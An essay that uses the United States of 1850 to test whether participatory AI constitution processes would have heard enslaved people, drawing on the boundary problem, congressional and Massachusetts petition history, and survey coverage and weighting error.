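# Whether participatory AI constitution processes would have heard enslaved people

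## The processes, the enslaved population of 1850 and what it means to be heard

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a company trains an AI model to follow. Companies mostly write these documents themselves, but since 2023 a few companies and non-profits have also run participatory processes, in which people outside the company propose, rate or debate the principles. The organizers usually argue that a small group of developers should not decide alone how a widely used system behaves.

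That reason carries weight only if the exercises can capture the views of people their society ignores, which is hard to check from inside that society. A historical case helps because historians know who went unheard and have considerable evidence about what those people would have said. In the United States of 1850, the law treated roughly one person in seven as property. If someone had run a present-day participatory process there, would the testimony of enslaved people, meaning their own accounts of what they had lived through, have reached the final text?

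### How a model learns from a constitution

Most of this work builds on Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in 2022. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on responses revised to fit excerpts from the constitution. They then use reinforcement learning, in which an AI model judges responses against the principles, replacing the human raters of the older method. These principles can be as short as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's current constitution is far longer and consists largely of explanation. The company has also experimented with training on documents that language models write, some of them about who Claude is. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its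 main audience as human, but OpenAI also trains its models towards it and tests them against it, so it is a constitution in the same sense.

Beltoft and colleagues think the method is attractive because it puts values into a text people can read and argue with, whereas ratings leave them implicit. This also makes public participation practical, because a member of the public can object to a sentence much more easily than to a million ratings.

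### The main exercises

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 US adults, recruited through a survey company and screened for some familiarity with generative AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, online software where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers selected statements that drew agreement across groups of like-minded voters and trained a model on the resulting constitution. It showed less social bias than a matching model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, on all nine dimensions tested, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. CIP thought this might be one of the first times that members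 of the public had intentionally directed a large language model's behaviour as a group. The research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI instead funded experiments by outside teams. In May 2023, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for trials of a "democratic process" for setting AI rules, each with at least 500 participants. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' projects ranged from video deliberation to mathematical guarantees of representation, but OpenAI had said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people across the digital divide, and that some found the people they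 recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

Two years later, OpenAI ran its own survey, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to read English, ranked four candidate responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for places where the participants disagreed with the Model Spec and drafted amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI has released the responses as a dataset called CoVal for studying disagreement.

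Two other series collect public opinion about AI more broadly. CIP's Global Dialogues are repeated surveys of people in dozens of countries. Meta's Community Forums are deliberative polls, in which participants discuss a question in small groups and hear from experts before answering. Meta ran one on generative AI with researchers at Stanford University in 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in these two series do not draft a constitution.

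### Who writes the constitutions in late 2026

Anthropic staff still write Claude's constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of the current text of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. The document also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, among them legal scholars, AI safety researchers, a priest and a bishop. It mentions no public panel like the one Collective Constitutional AI convened. *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), an interview with Askell from that October, still introduces her as the document's primary author.

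Anthropic consults more widely than that list suggests. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 people also took part in a study of what people want from AI. Anthropic drew these participants from users of its own product, and the study asked about hopes and fears but did not aim to draft principles. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of managers and specialists approves it. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one source of feedback among several.

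Beltoft and colleagues find Anthropic's direction troubling. The company's 2023 constitution borrowed openly from outside sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the current one rests on Anthropic's own reasoning, addressed to Claude. They even call it illegitimate. This seems too strong if the comparison is with the 2023 version, since quoting a UN declaration does not involve consulting anyone. Their broader point, that inviting comments does not give anyone power over the text, holds up better.

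### The enslaved population of 1850

The 1850 United States census counted 23,191,876 people, of whom 3,204,313 (13.8%) were enslaved and 434,495 were free Black people. Fifteen states permitted slavery, and enslaved people were the majority in two of them, South Carolina and Mississippi. The census also counted about 347,000 slaveholders, or about one for every nine enslaved people.

State law treated enslaved people as property that an owner could sell, mortgage or leave in a will. A child inherited the mother's status. Enslaved people could not vote, make a binding contract or enter a legally protected marriage, and courts in the slave states generally refused their testimony against white people. Federal law mostly reinforced this. The House of Representatives had resolved in 1837 that slaves did not have the right of petition, and the Fugitive Slave Act of September 1850 barred accused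 fugitives from testifying at their own hearings.

The federal Constitution added three-fifths of the enslaved population to the free population when it divided House seats among the states. Enslaved people therefore increased the representation of the states that held them but had no say in how anyone used it. Any test of a participatory process has to distinguish between counting people and learning from them.

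### Six conditions for being heard

An invitation alone does not get a person heard. Six things have to go right, roughly in this order:

1. Asked: the organisers count the person as part of the public whose views they want.
2. Reached: the invitation arrives, through a list, a survey panel or someone who knows where to go.
3. Able to take part: the person has the language, the literacy, the equipment and the time that the format demands.
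4. Free to speak: the person can answer candidly without fear of punishment.
5. Believed: the people who receive the testimony give it the credence it deserves.
6. Given effect: the testimony changes the final text.

Because every condition has to hold, a moderate chance of failing each one becomes a large chance of failing overall. If the conditions were independent, someone with a 90% chance of meeting each would meet all six only 53% of the time. In 1850 they were far from independent, because a slaveholder who could intercept an invitation could also forbid an enslaved person to attend and whip them for what they said. One hostile slaveholder could therefore make several conditions fail at once.

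Getting through the first five does not guarantee being heard either. The organisers could invite and find a woman enslaved in Virginia, have an interviewer take down her words where nobody would report her, and believe her whole account of how her children were sold. She could then propose that an AI model should never help anyone track down a person who has fled slavery. If the proposal went to a vote among a thousand participants, most of them free and white, and failed, the constitution would read the same as if she had not taken part.

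One could object that she was heard and then outvoted, as somebody is in every vote. This objection is right for most of what goes into an AI constitution. A participant who wanted a chattier assistant and lost has no complaint. For such questions a weaker standard would be enough, something like the one OpenAI accepted in June 2023, when CIP asked 1,000 Americans to rank their concerns about AI safety. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond to them.

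The weaker standard looks much worse when the vote decides whether the other voters may keep someone as property. A considered reply would leave the woman in Virginia enslaved. So the sixth condition has to require a change in the text, even though many fair procedures would fail that test on ordinary questions. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which Beltoft and colleagues borrow, makes the same distinction. It classes informing and consulting people as "tokenism" when nothing obliges those in power to act on what they learn. Beltoft and colleagues place the citizen input in their own proposal at that level too, and rely on a separate deliberative body with delegated authority to make decisions.

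A text can also protect people whom nobody heard. Article 4 of the Universal Declaration forbids slavery, and a developer could copy it into a constitution without meeting an enslaved person. The rule would be good, but it would not show whether the process could have revealed on its own that slavery is wrong.

### Two versions of the 1850 case

The imagined exercise needs organisers, and a lot depends on who they are.

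The organisers might share the norms of the people who had the money and standing to run a national exercise in 1850. Enslaved people and abolitionists of the time thought differently. Such organisers would probably define the public as citizens, or as white adults, and might then draw an excellent sample of it. That definition would exclude enslaved people from the start. Better translation, stronger anonymity or a cleverer voting rule would not help them, because these help only people who are already taking part. The participants might argue fiercely about slavery, as Congress did that year, but the data would still contain no objection from anyone enslaved.

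The organisers' norms would also shape moderation decisions that seem routine. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues removed hateful, offensive and irrelevant statements before the vote, and they acknowledge that this took judgement. Several slave states treated abolitionist writing as incendiary and punished people for circulating it. A moderator who shared that view could sincerely judge an antislavery statement offensive and delete it under a nearly identical rule.

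Alternatively, the organisers might hold today's norms but have to work inside a slave society. They would want enslaved people in the sample, and might well want to include extra ones. When OpenAI launched its grants, it noted that questions involving minority groups may require more participants from those groups. The organisers' difficulties would start later. Slaveholders would control access to the people they wanted to interview, and many of those people might be unable to read or afraid to speak. Careful design could help a great deal with these problems.

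The law would have constrained even these organisers. OpenAI asked its grant teams for ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law", a sensible limit for a company to set in 2023. In 1850 that law would have included the Fugitive Slave Act, and the organisers might have excluded the proposal from the woman in Virginia as unlawful before anyone voted on it.

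The organisers would also have to decide what to do about the other participants, who still hold the norms of 1850. Huang and colleagues tried to keep their own opinions out of the constitution and edited the public's principles as little as possible. Organisers who did the same in 1850 would pass the majority's views on to the model. They could instead override the majority and include the enslaved participants' claims, which would arguably be right. But the good result would come largely from the organisers' values, so it would be weak evidence that participation works.

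Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens that decides which provisions enter a constitution, and varied the share of citizens who act in bad faith. When developers held at least three-quarters of the seats, almost no harmful provisions got in, however many citizens were malicious. The model assumes, as they state, that no developer acts in bad faith. Organisers with today's norms might come close to meeting that assumption on slavery. If the organisers had shared the norms of 1850, the same reserved seats would have kept enslaved people's claims out, and the organisers would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

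## Who counts as the public that is asked

Before the organisers of a participatory process collect views, they have to decide whose views to collect. They cannot settle this by a vote, because somebody has to choose the voters first, and an earlier vote on who may vote would raise the same question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) credits the name to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote of the problem of the unit, or of inclusion, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote of "constituting the demos", the demos being the people who share in ruling.

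In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed leaving each people to define itself. Dahl replied that a small ruling group could then declare itself the people and call its rule a democracy. Under Schumpeter's proposal, enslaved people in 1850 would have had no claim to be asked, because white men had decided long before that they were the people who governed the United States, and nobody could criticise that decision.

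### Citizens, subjects and people affected

Most real electorates are limited to citizens. This rule is easy to apply, and it gives the vote to people who will probably have to live with the result. But existing citizens write the law of citizenship, so the rule mostly hides the problem of deciding who should be included. No slave state treated enslaved people as citizens in 1850, so a process limited to citizens would have excluded all of them.

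Dahl argued in 1989 that a government owes a vote to every adult bound by its laws, except transients and people proved mentally incapable. Vuko Andrić argues for a principle of this kind in the collection *The Boundary Problem*. Enslaved people plainly qualify. States tried them for crimes such as theft, which answers a slaveholder who might have said that the law governed them only through their owners, as it governed livestock. Even the southern case for counting three-fifths of the enslaved population relied on the law treating enslaved people as more than property. James Madison, setting out that case in 1788, wrote that the law regarded an enslaved man "as a moral person, not as a mere article of property", partly because it punished him for violence against others.

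Being subject to the rules is an awkward test of who should be asked about an AI constitution, because the document binds a model rather than a population. Users are subject to it in a loose sense, when the model refuses a request. An enslaved woman who had never used the model would not be subject to it even in that sense, but a slave catcher could ask the model to work out where she had gone. She would have a claim to a say because the model's answer would affect her.

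The third principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin, who takes this principle furthest, argued in 2007 that organisers cannot identify the affected people in advance, because who they are depends on what the voters decide and which options reach the ballot. If nobody puts slavery on the agenda, an organiser could sincerely report that nothing on the ballot affects enslaved people in particular. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that in an ideal world democracy would have no limit on who gets the vote.

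*Defining the demos* criticises this approach because democracy is about agency, and some beings have interests without being agents. It argues instead for limiting what a demos may do, much as individuals may act freely but may not injure others. If enforced, such a limit would have protected enslaved people whether or not they had a vote. Using agency to decide who belongs to the demos would have been riskier. Enslaved adults were obviously agents, and the criminal law treated them as such, but in 1854 the proslavery writer George Fitzhugh described a Black man as a grown-up child who needed governing like one. An organiser who agreed with Fitzhugh could have excluded enslaved people while believing he was applying the test correctly.

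The affected-interests principle can go wrong in the same way, even when the person applying it hates slavery. John Quincy Adams, a former president who sat in the House of Representatives for Massachusetts, told correspondents in 1835 that people in free states should not petition Congress to end slavery in the District of Columbia. *John Quincy Adams, Slavery, and the Disappearance of the Right of Petition* (1991) quotes his reason, which was that it was unjust to change one class's rights "upon the petition of another not to be affected themselves". He meant the District's slaveholders, whose property was at stake. The people they held were far more affected, but his argument left them out. Of the three principles, this one suits an AI constitution best, but it helps enslaved people only if the organisers recognise that they have interests.

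### Athens, Congress and the Supreme Court

Some present-day exercises choose their members by lot, and Beltoft and colleagues propose filling the citizen seats on their deliberative body the same way. Classical Athens is a well-known precedent. It drew lots for its Council of 500, its jurors and most of its officials, and used a randomising machine to select the juries. Only male citizens over thirty could enter these draws, so even a perfectly fair lottery could not select women, resident foreigners or enslaved people.

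Athenian citizens could extend citizen rights to more people, and occasionally did when they needed soldiers or sailors. In 406 BC they freed enslaved men who had rowed in the fleet at Arginusae and gave them citizen rights. After a military defeat in 338 BC, the politician Hyperides proposed freeing many more to defend the city, and an opponent prosecuted him for making an illegal proposal. In both cases existing citizens decided whether to admit enslaved men, who had no say in the decision.

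Congress faced the question directly in 1837. Readex's *An Engine of the Most Diabolical Oppression* reproduces that January's version of the House "gag rule", which set aside every paper about slavery without printing or any further action. On 6 February Adams told the Speaker that he had a paper from people who declared themselves to be slaves, and asked whether the rule covered it. According to the record in Zulick's *Gag Rule Controversy*, Julius Alford of Georgia threatened to move that the House burn the paper, and Dixon Lewis of Alabama wanted to censure Adams for extending to slaves "a privilege only belonging to freemen". Adams let this go on for some time before mentioning that the petitioners wanted the opposite of abolition.

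Being free did not guarantee a respectful reception either. The same day, John Patton of Virginia examined another antislavery petition, which Adams had said came from nine ladies of Fredericksburg. Patton said that no lady had signed it and that the one name he recognised was a free Black woman's. The House voted 131 to 50 to suspend its rules so that he could move to return it.

Five days later the House resolved, by 162 votes to 18, on a proposal by William Taylor of New York, that slaves did not possess the right of petition "secured to the people of the United States". A second resolution declared that the House could not receive such petitions with due regard to its own dignity, the Constitution and the rights of a "large class of citizens" in the South and West, meaning the slaveholders. The contemporary report in Georgia Historic Newspapers describes the second resolution as replacing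 Taylor's, but the House voted on each.

*John Quincy Adams, Slavery, and the Disappearance of the Right of Petition* records that Adams dismissed the resolutions as "mere opinions of a majority of the House", and he was right about their legal force. For the 1850 case, the opinions matter more than the legal force because the organisers of a national exercise would probably have come from the same circles as the congressmen.

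Adams thought the House was wrong. In an 1837 letter to his constituents, *John Quincy Adams to the Inhabitants of the 12th Congressional District*, he concluded that enslaved people had a right of petition, as men and as members of the community, however degraded. He concluded this even though he suspected that a slaveholder was behind the petition. But he was unsure whether enslaved people could petition for anything incompatible with being slaves. A participatory process run on Adams's terms might have invited them to comment on an AI model's manners, or on cruelty, while ruling their freedom out of scope.

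The Supreme Court went further in 1857. Dred Scott, an enslaved man whose owner had taken him to live on free soil, sued for his freedom in federal court. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that he had no right to sue, because no descendant of enslaved Africans, enslaved or free, could be a citizen under the Constitution. Taney also treated "people of the United States" and "citizens" as synonyms, so no one could belong to the people without being a citizen. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in dissent that free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified, so they were among the people who had made it. Even his argument did not cover enslaved people. The ruling came too late to bind anyone in 1850, but it gave legal form to a view that most of the House had voted for twenty years earlier.

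### The Massachusetts petitions

In 1641 the colony of Massachusetts allowed every man, "whether Inhabitant or fforeiner, free or not free", to petition any public court, council or town meeting. The provision covered only men, but it did not require them to be citizens or free. *John Quincy Adams, Slavery, and the Disappearance of the Right of Petition* quotes it in a footnote.

Enslaved people in Massachusetts did petition. In January 1773 a man who signed himself Felix wrote to the governor and legislature on behalf of many others in Boston and nearby towns. He wrote, "We have no City. No Country," which closely fits the boundary problem. That April, Felix Holbrook (probably the same man) and three others circulated a printed letter asking the legislature for one day a week to work for themselves, so they could save to buy their freedom. A 1774 petition went further, arguing that the petitioners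 were born free and had never given up their freedom by any agreement. In January 1777, after independence, the free Black leader Prince Hall and seven other men asked for a law that would free adults at once and children at 21. They complained that they had already waited through petition after petition.

The legislators read at least some of this. In 1773 a committee considered the first petition, but the House postponed the matter. In 1774 the House and Council passed a bill against importing enslaved people, which was much less than the petitioners wanted, and the royal governor refused his assent. In 1777 a committee drafted a bill to end slavery in the state. The House shelved it and wrote to the Continental Congress for advice, apparently because it feared offending the southern states during the war, and no emancipation law followed.

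Slavery in Massachusetts ended in the courts. The state constitution of 1780 began by declaring that "all men are born free and equal". Elizabeth Freeman, Quock Walker and other enslaved people sued for their freedom and won, and in 1783 Chief Justice William Cushing told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with the new constitution.

The petitions show that an eighteenth-century legislature could receive statements from enslaved people and keep functioning, but not that anyone had asked for those statements. The petitioners had to organise, find people who could write, and approach the legislature themselves. Enslaved people were perhaps one in fifty of that colony's population. In South Carolina, where they were the majority, a legislature would have had much more to fear from the same petition.

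### Exclusion by definition

These cases make it possible to state the argument for exclusion exactly:

1. A participatory process collects views only from the public that its organisers define.
2. The organisers settle the definition before anyone takes part.
3. Organisers with the dominant norms of 1850 would have applied those norms in settling it.
4. Under those norms, enslaved people did not belong to the public.
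5. So the process would not have heard enslaved people, however well everything after the definition worked.

The first premise is slightly too strong, since a free participant could pass on what an enslaved person had told her, but this would be a poor substitute for the enslaved person's own testimony. Beltoft and colleagues agree with the second premise. They write that the choice of participants embeds value judgements that no democratic process has authorised, and that every founding of a constitution has this difficulty. The third premise limits the argument to organisers who shared the norms of 1850.

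The fourth premise needs more care, because people of the time distinguished between submitting a view and sharing in a decision. The evidence that white Americans would have refused enslaved people a vote is overwhelming, but the Massachusetts record and Adams's letter show real disagreement about petitions. An exercise that only collected statements might therefore have been more likely to admit enslaved people than one that also let them vote. Collective Constitutional AI let participants submit statements and vote on them. Huang and colleagues count it as a mark of fairness that each participant had an equal ability to do both, which in 1850 would have let an enslaved man cancel out his owner's vote.

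Read literally, the definition of the public in Collective Constitutional AI would not have "excluded by definition" enslaved people. The paper defines the public as the adult population of the United States, with a sample balanced by age, gender, income and geography, and does not mention citizenship. An enslaved woman of thirty in Virginia was an adult living in the United States, so she would have counted. This wording is more inclusive than the definitions used by the House, the Supreme Court and the Athenians.

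Organisers in 1850 might not have read a broad definition of the public literally, since American judges disagreed about whether language at least as broad covered enslaved people. Cushing held that "all men" in the Massachusetts constitution did. Virginia's Declaration of Rights had a very similar clause, and in 1806 a Virginia judge, George Wythe, relied on it to hold that freedom was everyone's birthright. The state's highest court rejected his reasoning. Judge St. George Tucker, who had published a plan for gradual emancipation, wrote that the clause covered "free citizens, or aliens only". In 1857 Taney also read the Declaration of Independence narrowly. He admitted that its words "would seem to embrace the whole human family", but held that the men who wrote it could not have meant to include enslaved people.

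Tucker's reading is the closest parallel because it included foreigners, the main group added when a public is widened from citizens to adults. On this evidence, most organisers in 1850 would have taken "US adults" to mean free adults, probably without noticing that they had excluded anyone. Organisers in Boston with abolitionist friends might have read it differently. The wording would have had to mention enslaved people explicitly to prevent accidental exclusion, as the Massachusetts rule of 1641 did with "free or not free". The 1850 census had a separate schedule for "slave inhabitants", a phrase organisers could have used.

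The rest of the design would have encouraged the narrow reading. An organiser balancing the sample by income would have had no bracket for someone the law counted as another person's property. Huang and colleagues also use "U.S. adults", "the American public" and "everyday Americans" interchangeably. This does little harm in 2024, but in 1850 many readers would have thought that "the American public" obviously excluded enslaved people.

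Even the literal reading leaves out people who had escaped to Canada. They were no longer part of the US adult population, although they were still property under American law and many had family in the slave states. They were also among the people best able to describe slavery without fear of being whipped. Ashwini Vasanthakumar's paper in *The Boundary Problem* discusses the political stake that forced emigrants in general keep in the country they left.

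### A nation as the public

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample cannot represent everyone whom language models affect, and that they chose the United States partly because several of the team lived there. Beltoft and colleagues adopt a more demanding standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. They want developers to take account of representatives of all affected people. Yet they propose national AI constitutions, with Denmark as the example. The participants are "citizens", a word they never define, and the suggested starting values include the results of a survey of 300,000 Danes.

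They choose a nation because a government has a mandate and can be held accountable, whereas they think companies that deploy a model worldwide are not fully accountable anywhere. Also, no body represents every affected person in the world, and a country that waited for one would be left with the values of foreign companies. This is a fair case for having a Danish institution run the process, but it does not show that only Danes should take part.

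If "citizens" has its legal meaning, the process excludes the roughly one in ten residents of Denmark who are not Danish citizens. Yet Denmark lets foreign residents vote in local elections, some only after several years of residence. The exclusion matters more because the proposal envisages using the model in public services, where a caseworker could use it to summarise an asylum seeker's claim. The asylum seeker would have more at stake than almost any Dane in how the model treats doubtful stories, but could not sit on the body that decides this.

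People abroad are even further from being consulted. Beltoft and colleagues recognise that a national model will operate across borders, but they treat this as a conflict between legal systems, which the constitution should leave open until someone deploys the model. That may be sensible for data protection law, but it gives no say to people in other countries whom the model affects. Their plan to record minority positions in the constitution would not help these people either, since only participants can have a dissent recorded.

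Defining the public is easier in Denmark than in the United Arab Emirates, which also has a national model programme, the Falcon models, but where citizens are only about a tenth of residents. Most of the rest are foreign workers, many of whom need an employer's sponsorship to stay. If the Emirates copied the Danish procedure and asked only citizens, the process could pass every test that Beltoft and colleagues simulate while consulting almost none of the country's labourers. That would be uncomfortably close to the exclusion of enslaved people in 1850, although foreign workers, unlike enslaved people, can in principle go home.

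A process can include people beyond its citizens without including everyone on Earth. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* answers the charge that the principle is unworkable partly by limiting it to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and it does not propose replacing existing memberships. A Danish body could keep its citizen members and add seats for groups whose essential interests are at stake, starting with asylum seekers. Enslaved people would have qualified under this test before anyone else in the United States. But the organisers would still have had to notice what was at stake for them, which even Adams had failed to do in 1835.

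## Whether sampling would have reached enslaved people

Even if the organisers had decided that "US adults" included enslaved adults, they would still have had to find them. A survey draws its participants from a sampling frame, a list or pool that represents the population, such as a register of addresses or the members of an online panel. Someone missing from the frame cannot enter the sample, however carefully the organisers draw it. Statisticians call this coverage error. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Coverage error* applies the term to any mismatch between frame and population, including duplicate entries, but the danger in the 1850 case is omission.

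### How large the error would be

The survey statistician James Lepkowski, in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, gives a formula for the error that omission causes in an average:

bias = share of the population excluded × (average among those covered − average among those excluded)

Nobody polled Americans about abolition in 1850, so the levels of support in this example are made up. Suppose 30% of free people and 98% of enslaved people favoured abolition, and a survey's sampling frame left out enslaved people, who were 13.8% of the population. The survey would report 30% support, while the true figure would be 0.862 × 30 + 0.138 × 98, or about 39%. It would understate support by about 9.4 percentage points, which is the enslaved share of the population multiplied by the difference in support between the two groups, 0.138 × (98 − 30).

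A bigger sample would not help. With 1,000 participants, random chance would usually move the result by less than three percentage points either way. With 100,000, that would fall to less than 0.3 points, and the organisers would be much more confident of the same wrong answer. Anthropic's study of almost 81,000 of its own users covered 159 countries and 70 languages, but even with ten times as many participants, the company would have learned nothing about people who do not use its product.

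The error also varies from question to question. If 60% of free people and 60% of enslaved people wanted an AI model to keep its answers short, leaving out enslaved people would cause no error on that question. The organisers could therefore find that their survey matched outside evidence on a dozen everyday matters and still be wrong by nine percentage points on slavery.

In South Carolina, the error would have reversed the result. *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* gives the state's enslaved population in 1850 as 384,984, or 57.6% of its 668,507 people. The table repeats the calculation for the state and adds a more realistic version in which hardly any free South Carolinians favour abolition. In every row, 98% of enslaved people favour it.

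| Population | Enslaved share | Free people in favour (what the survey reports) | Everyone in favour | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.8% | 30% | 39% | −9 |
| South Carolina | 57.6% | 30% | 69% | −39 |
| South Carolina, few free supporters | 57.6% | 2% | 57% | −55 |

The majority for abolition in South Carolina depends little on the invented numbers. If at least 87% of enslaved people there favoured abolition, most of the state's population favoured it, even if no free person did.

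Lepkowski notes that survey designers usually know neither what share of the population a survey excludes nor how the opinions of the excluded differ from those of the people included. Organisers in 1850 could have got the share from the census, but to learn how opinions differed, they would have had to talk to enslaved people.

### Why reweighting cannot fix it

Survey organisations usually try to correct for imperfect sampling frames by weighting the answers afterwards. If women are half the population but only 40% of the sample, the analysts count each woman's answers 1.25 times. In 1850, the effect of this correction would have depended on whether the organisers weighted by legal status.

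If the organisers weighted the sample to match a population that included enslaved people, the calculation would fail, and they would almost certainly notice. Enslaved people would be 13.8% of the population and 0% of the sample, so no weight could raise their share to 13.8%. *Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, makes the general point that the standard method is undefined when the sample contains no one from a group in the population.

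Weighting a sample that lacked enslaved people only by age, sex, income and region would produce no error. It would give their share to free people who resembled them on those four traits. For example, free women of about thirty in Virginia, possibly including her owner, would stand in for an enslaved woman of thirty there.

Weighting a sample of free people to match the total population can be worse than not weighting at all. In the 1850 census, the slave states had 41% of the total population but only 32% of the free population. Suppose 42% of free people in the free states favoured abolition and 5% in the slave states did, which averages to the 30% used above. A sample of free people would appear to contain too few southerners, so the organisers would weight them up to 41%, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 27%, further from the true 39%. In South Carolina, each free participant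 would count about 2.4 times. The three-fifths clause had a similar effect on seats in the House, but the weights would go further because they would credit free southerners with the whole enslaved population instead of three-fifths of it.

Weighting methods assume that everyone has some chance of responding. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls this "an idealization", because most surveys include a small fraction of people who will never answer. In 1850, enslaved people would have made that fraction about one in seven. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) concludes that correcting for people with no chance of inclusion requires additional information about them. Without it, according to *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018), analysts can extend their results to these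 people only on the basis of subjective belief. In 1850, such beliefs would have included the claim, made by many slaveholders, that enslaved people were content.

Weighting helps when the people missed are similar to the people reached. Uruguay's 2023 census missed some groups more than others, and *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) adjusts for this using small local areas and then age, sex and department. According to the paper, the correction is incomplete where the omitted people differ in ways those categories don't capture. Enslaved people differed in this way from free people of the same age, sex and area.

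### The slave schedules

One sampling frame, the separate census schedule for "slave inhabitants", did include nearly every enslaved person in the country. The National Archives' *1850 Census Records* lists the columns of this schedule and the one for free people. On the free schedule, census takers recorded each person's name, birthplace and whether they could read and write, and men's occupations. On the slave schedule, they recorded the owner's name and, under it, a number, age, sex and colour for each enslaved person. They also noted disabilities, and how many people had recently escaped or gained their freedom.

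The anonymity was deliberate. Paterson's *The 1850 and 1860 Census, Schedule 2, Slave Inhabitants* reproduces the Senate debate of 9 April 1850. The draft form had columns for enslaved people's names and birthplaces, and for the number of children each woman had borne. Andrew Butler of South Carolina saw no use for the names and moved to replace them with numbers. George Badger of North Carolina asked what anybody wanted with names like "Big Cuff or Little Cuff", and some senators laughed. Joseph Underwood of Kentucky, also a slave state, pointed out that the census taker had to consider each person separately to record an age, so writing down a name would save time. The Senate sided with Butler.

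William King of Alabama then had the birthplaces removed. He also objected to the column on children, arguing that only the mother could give the number, and that in nine cases out of ten a woman who had borne ten or fifteen children could not say how many. William Seward of New York answered that no woman could have forgotten, and that if any had, he wanted to know about it. The Senate struck out that column too.

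The southern senators said they were worried about expense and accuracy. Paterson thinks the real purpose was to hide the humanity of enslaved people, and his evidence is good. Slaveholders routinely named enslaved people in deeds, mortgages and wills. Thomas Rusk of Texas also more or less admitted a political motive when he warned that speakers might use the information to stir up one section of the country against another.

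No senator in the debate seriously proposed having census takers question enslaved people themselves. The law required free people over twenty to answer and set a thirty-dollar fine for refusing. The owner usually answered for the people he held, and Paterson suggests that an overseer did so when the owner lived elsewhere. A few census takers wrote down enslaved people's names anyway, including those in Bowie County, Texas, and Scott County, Tennessee. The census also had a schedule for people who had died in the previous year, which listed enslaved people by name.

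A statistician could have drawn a good random sample from these forms. IPUMS's *Enslaved Population Data Description* describes a modern transcription that lists 3,203,109 people in 358,095 holdings and identifies each person by a holding number and a person number. The sample might have included person 7 in a particular holding, a Black woman aged thirty. Nobody on the farm would have known her by that number, so the organisers would have had to ask her owner which woman the census taker had meant, and then ask him to let her talk.

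Solomon Northup was a free man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery in 1841. DocsTeach identifies him in the census schedule for Avoyelles Parish, Louisiana, as a man listed under the name of his owner, Edwin Epps. The schedule gives his age as 35, but he was in his early forties. He got a letter out in 1852, and a lawyer, Henry Northup, travelled to Louisiana to free him. The lawyer knew Solomon's name and the town on the postmark, but could not find him at first because everyone there knew him as Platt. A survey organiser with only the census form would have had much less information.

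Even so, the schedules would have been a far better frame than one without enslaved people. A random sample of 1,002 people from the whole population would have included about 138 enslaved people. If their owners had refused every interview, the survey's estimate would have been just as wrong as if the frame had omitted them, but the organisers would have had about 138 blank records to explain. Lepkowski distinguishes non-response, when sampled people don't answer, from non-coverage, when people are missing from the frame. Designers know at least something about non-respondents but almost nothing about people outside the frame, and can easily forget that they exist.

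### Recruitment for Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues recruited their 1,002 participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company. Such companies mostly supply people who have signed up to take online surveys. The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and geography, but could not add race because they depended on PureSpectrum's demographic tools. A similar panel in 1850 could have matched the country on age, gender and geography without including a single enslaved person, and the organisers would not have been able to detect the omission from the traits they recorded.

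Candidates also had to pass a screening test with two multiple-choice questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other which news they had read in the last four months. The paper's main text implies that choosing generative AI in either question was enough, but according to its appendix and the project's announcement, only people who chose it in both could take part.

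In their announcement, Huang and colleagues say they added the test because people in a pilot without it were confused and submitted off-topic statements. They quote a long, incoherent one about somebody going on vacation. They had tried other ways of explaining the subject, and they assumed the test would not bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

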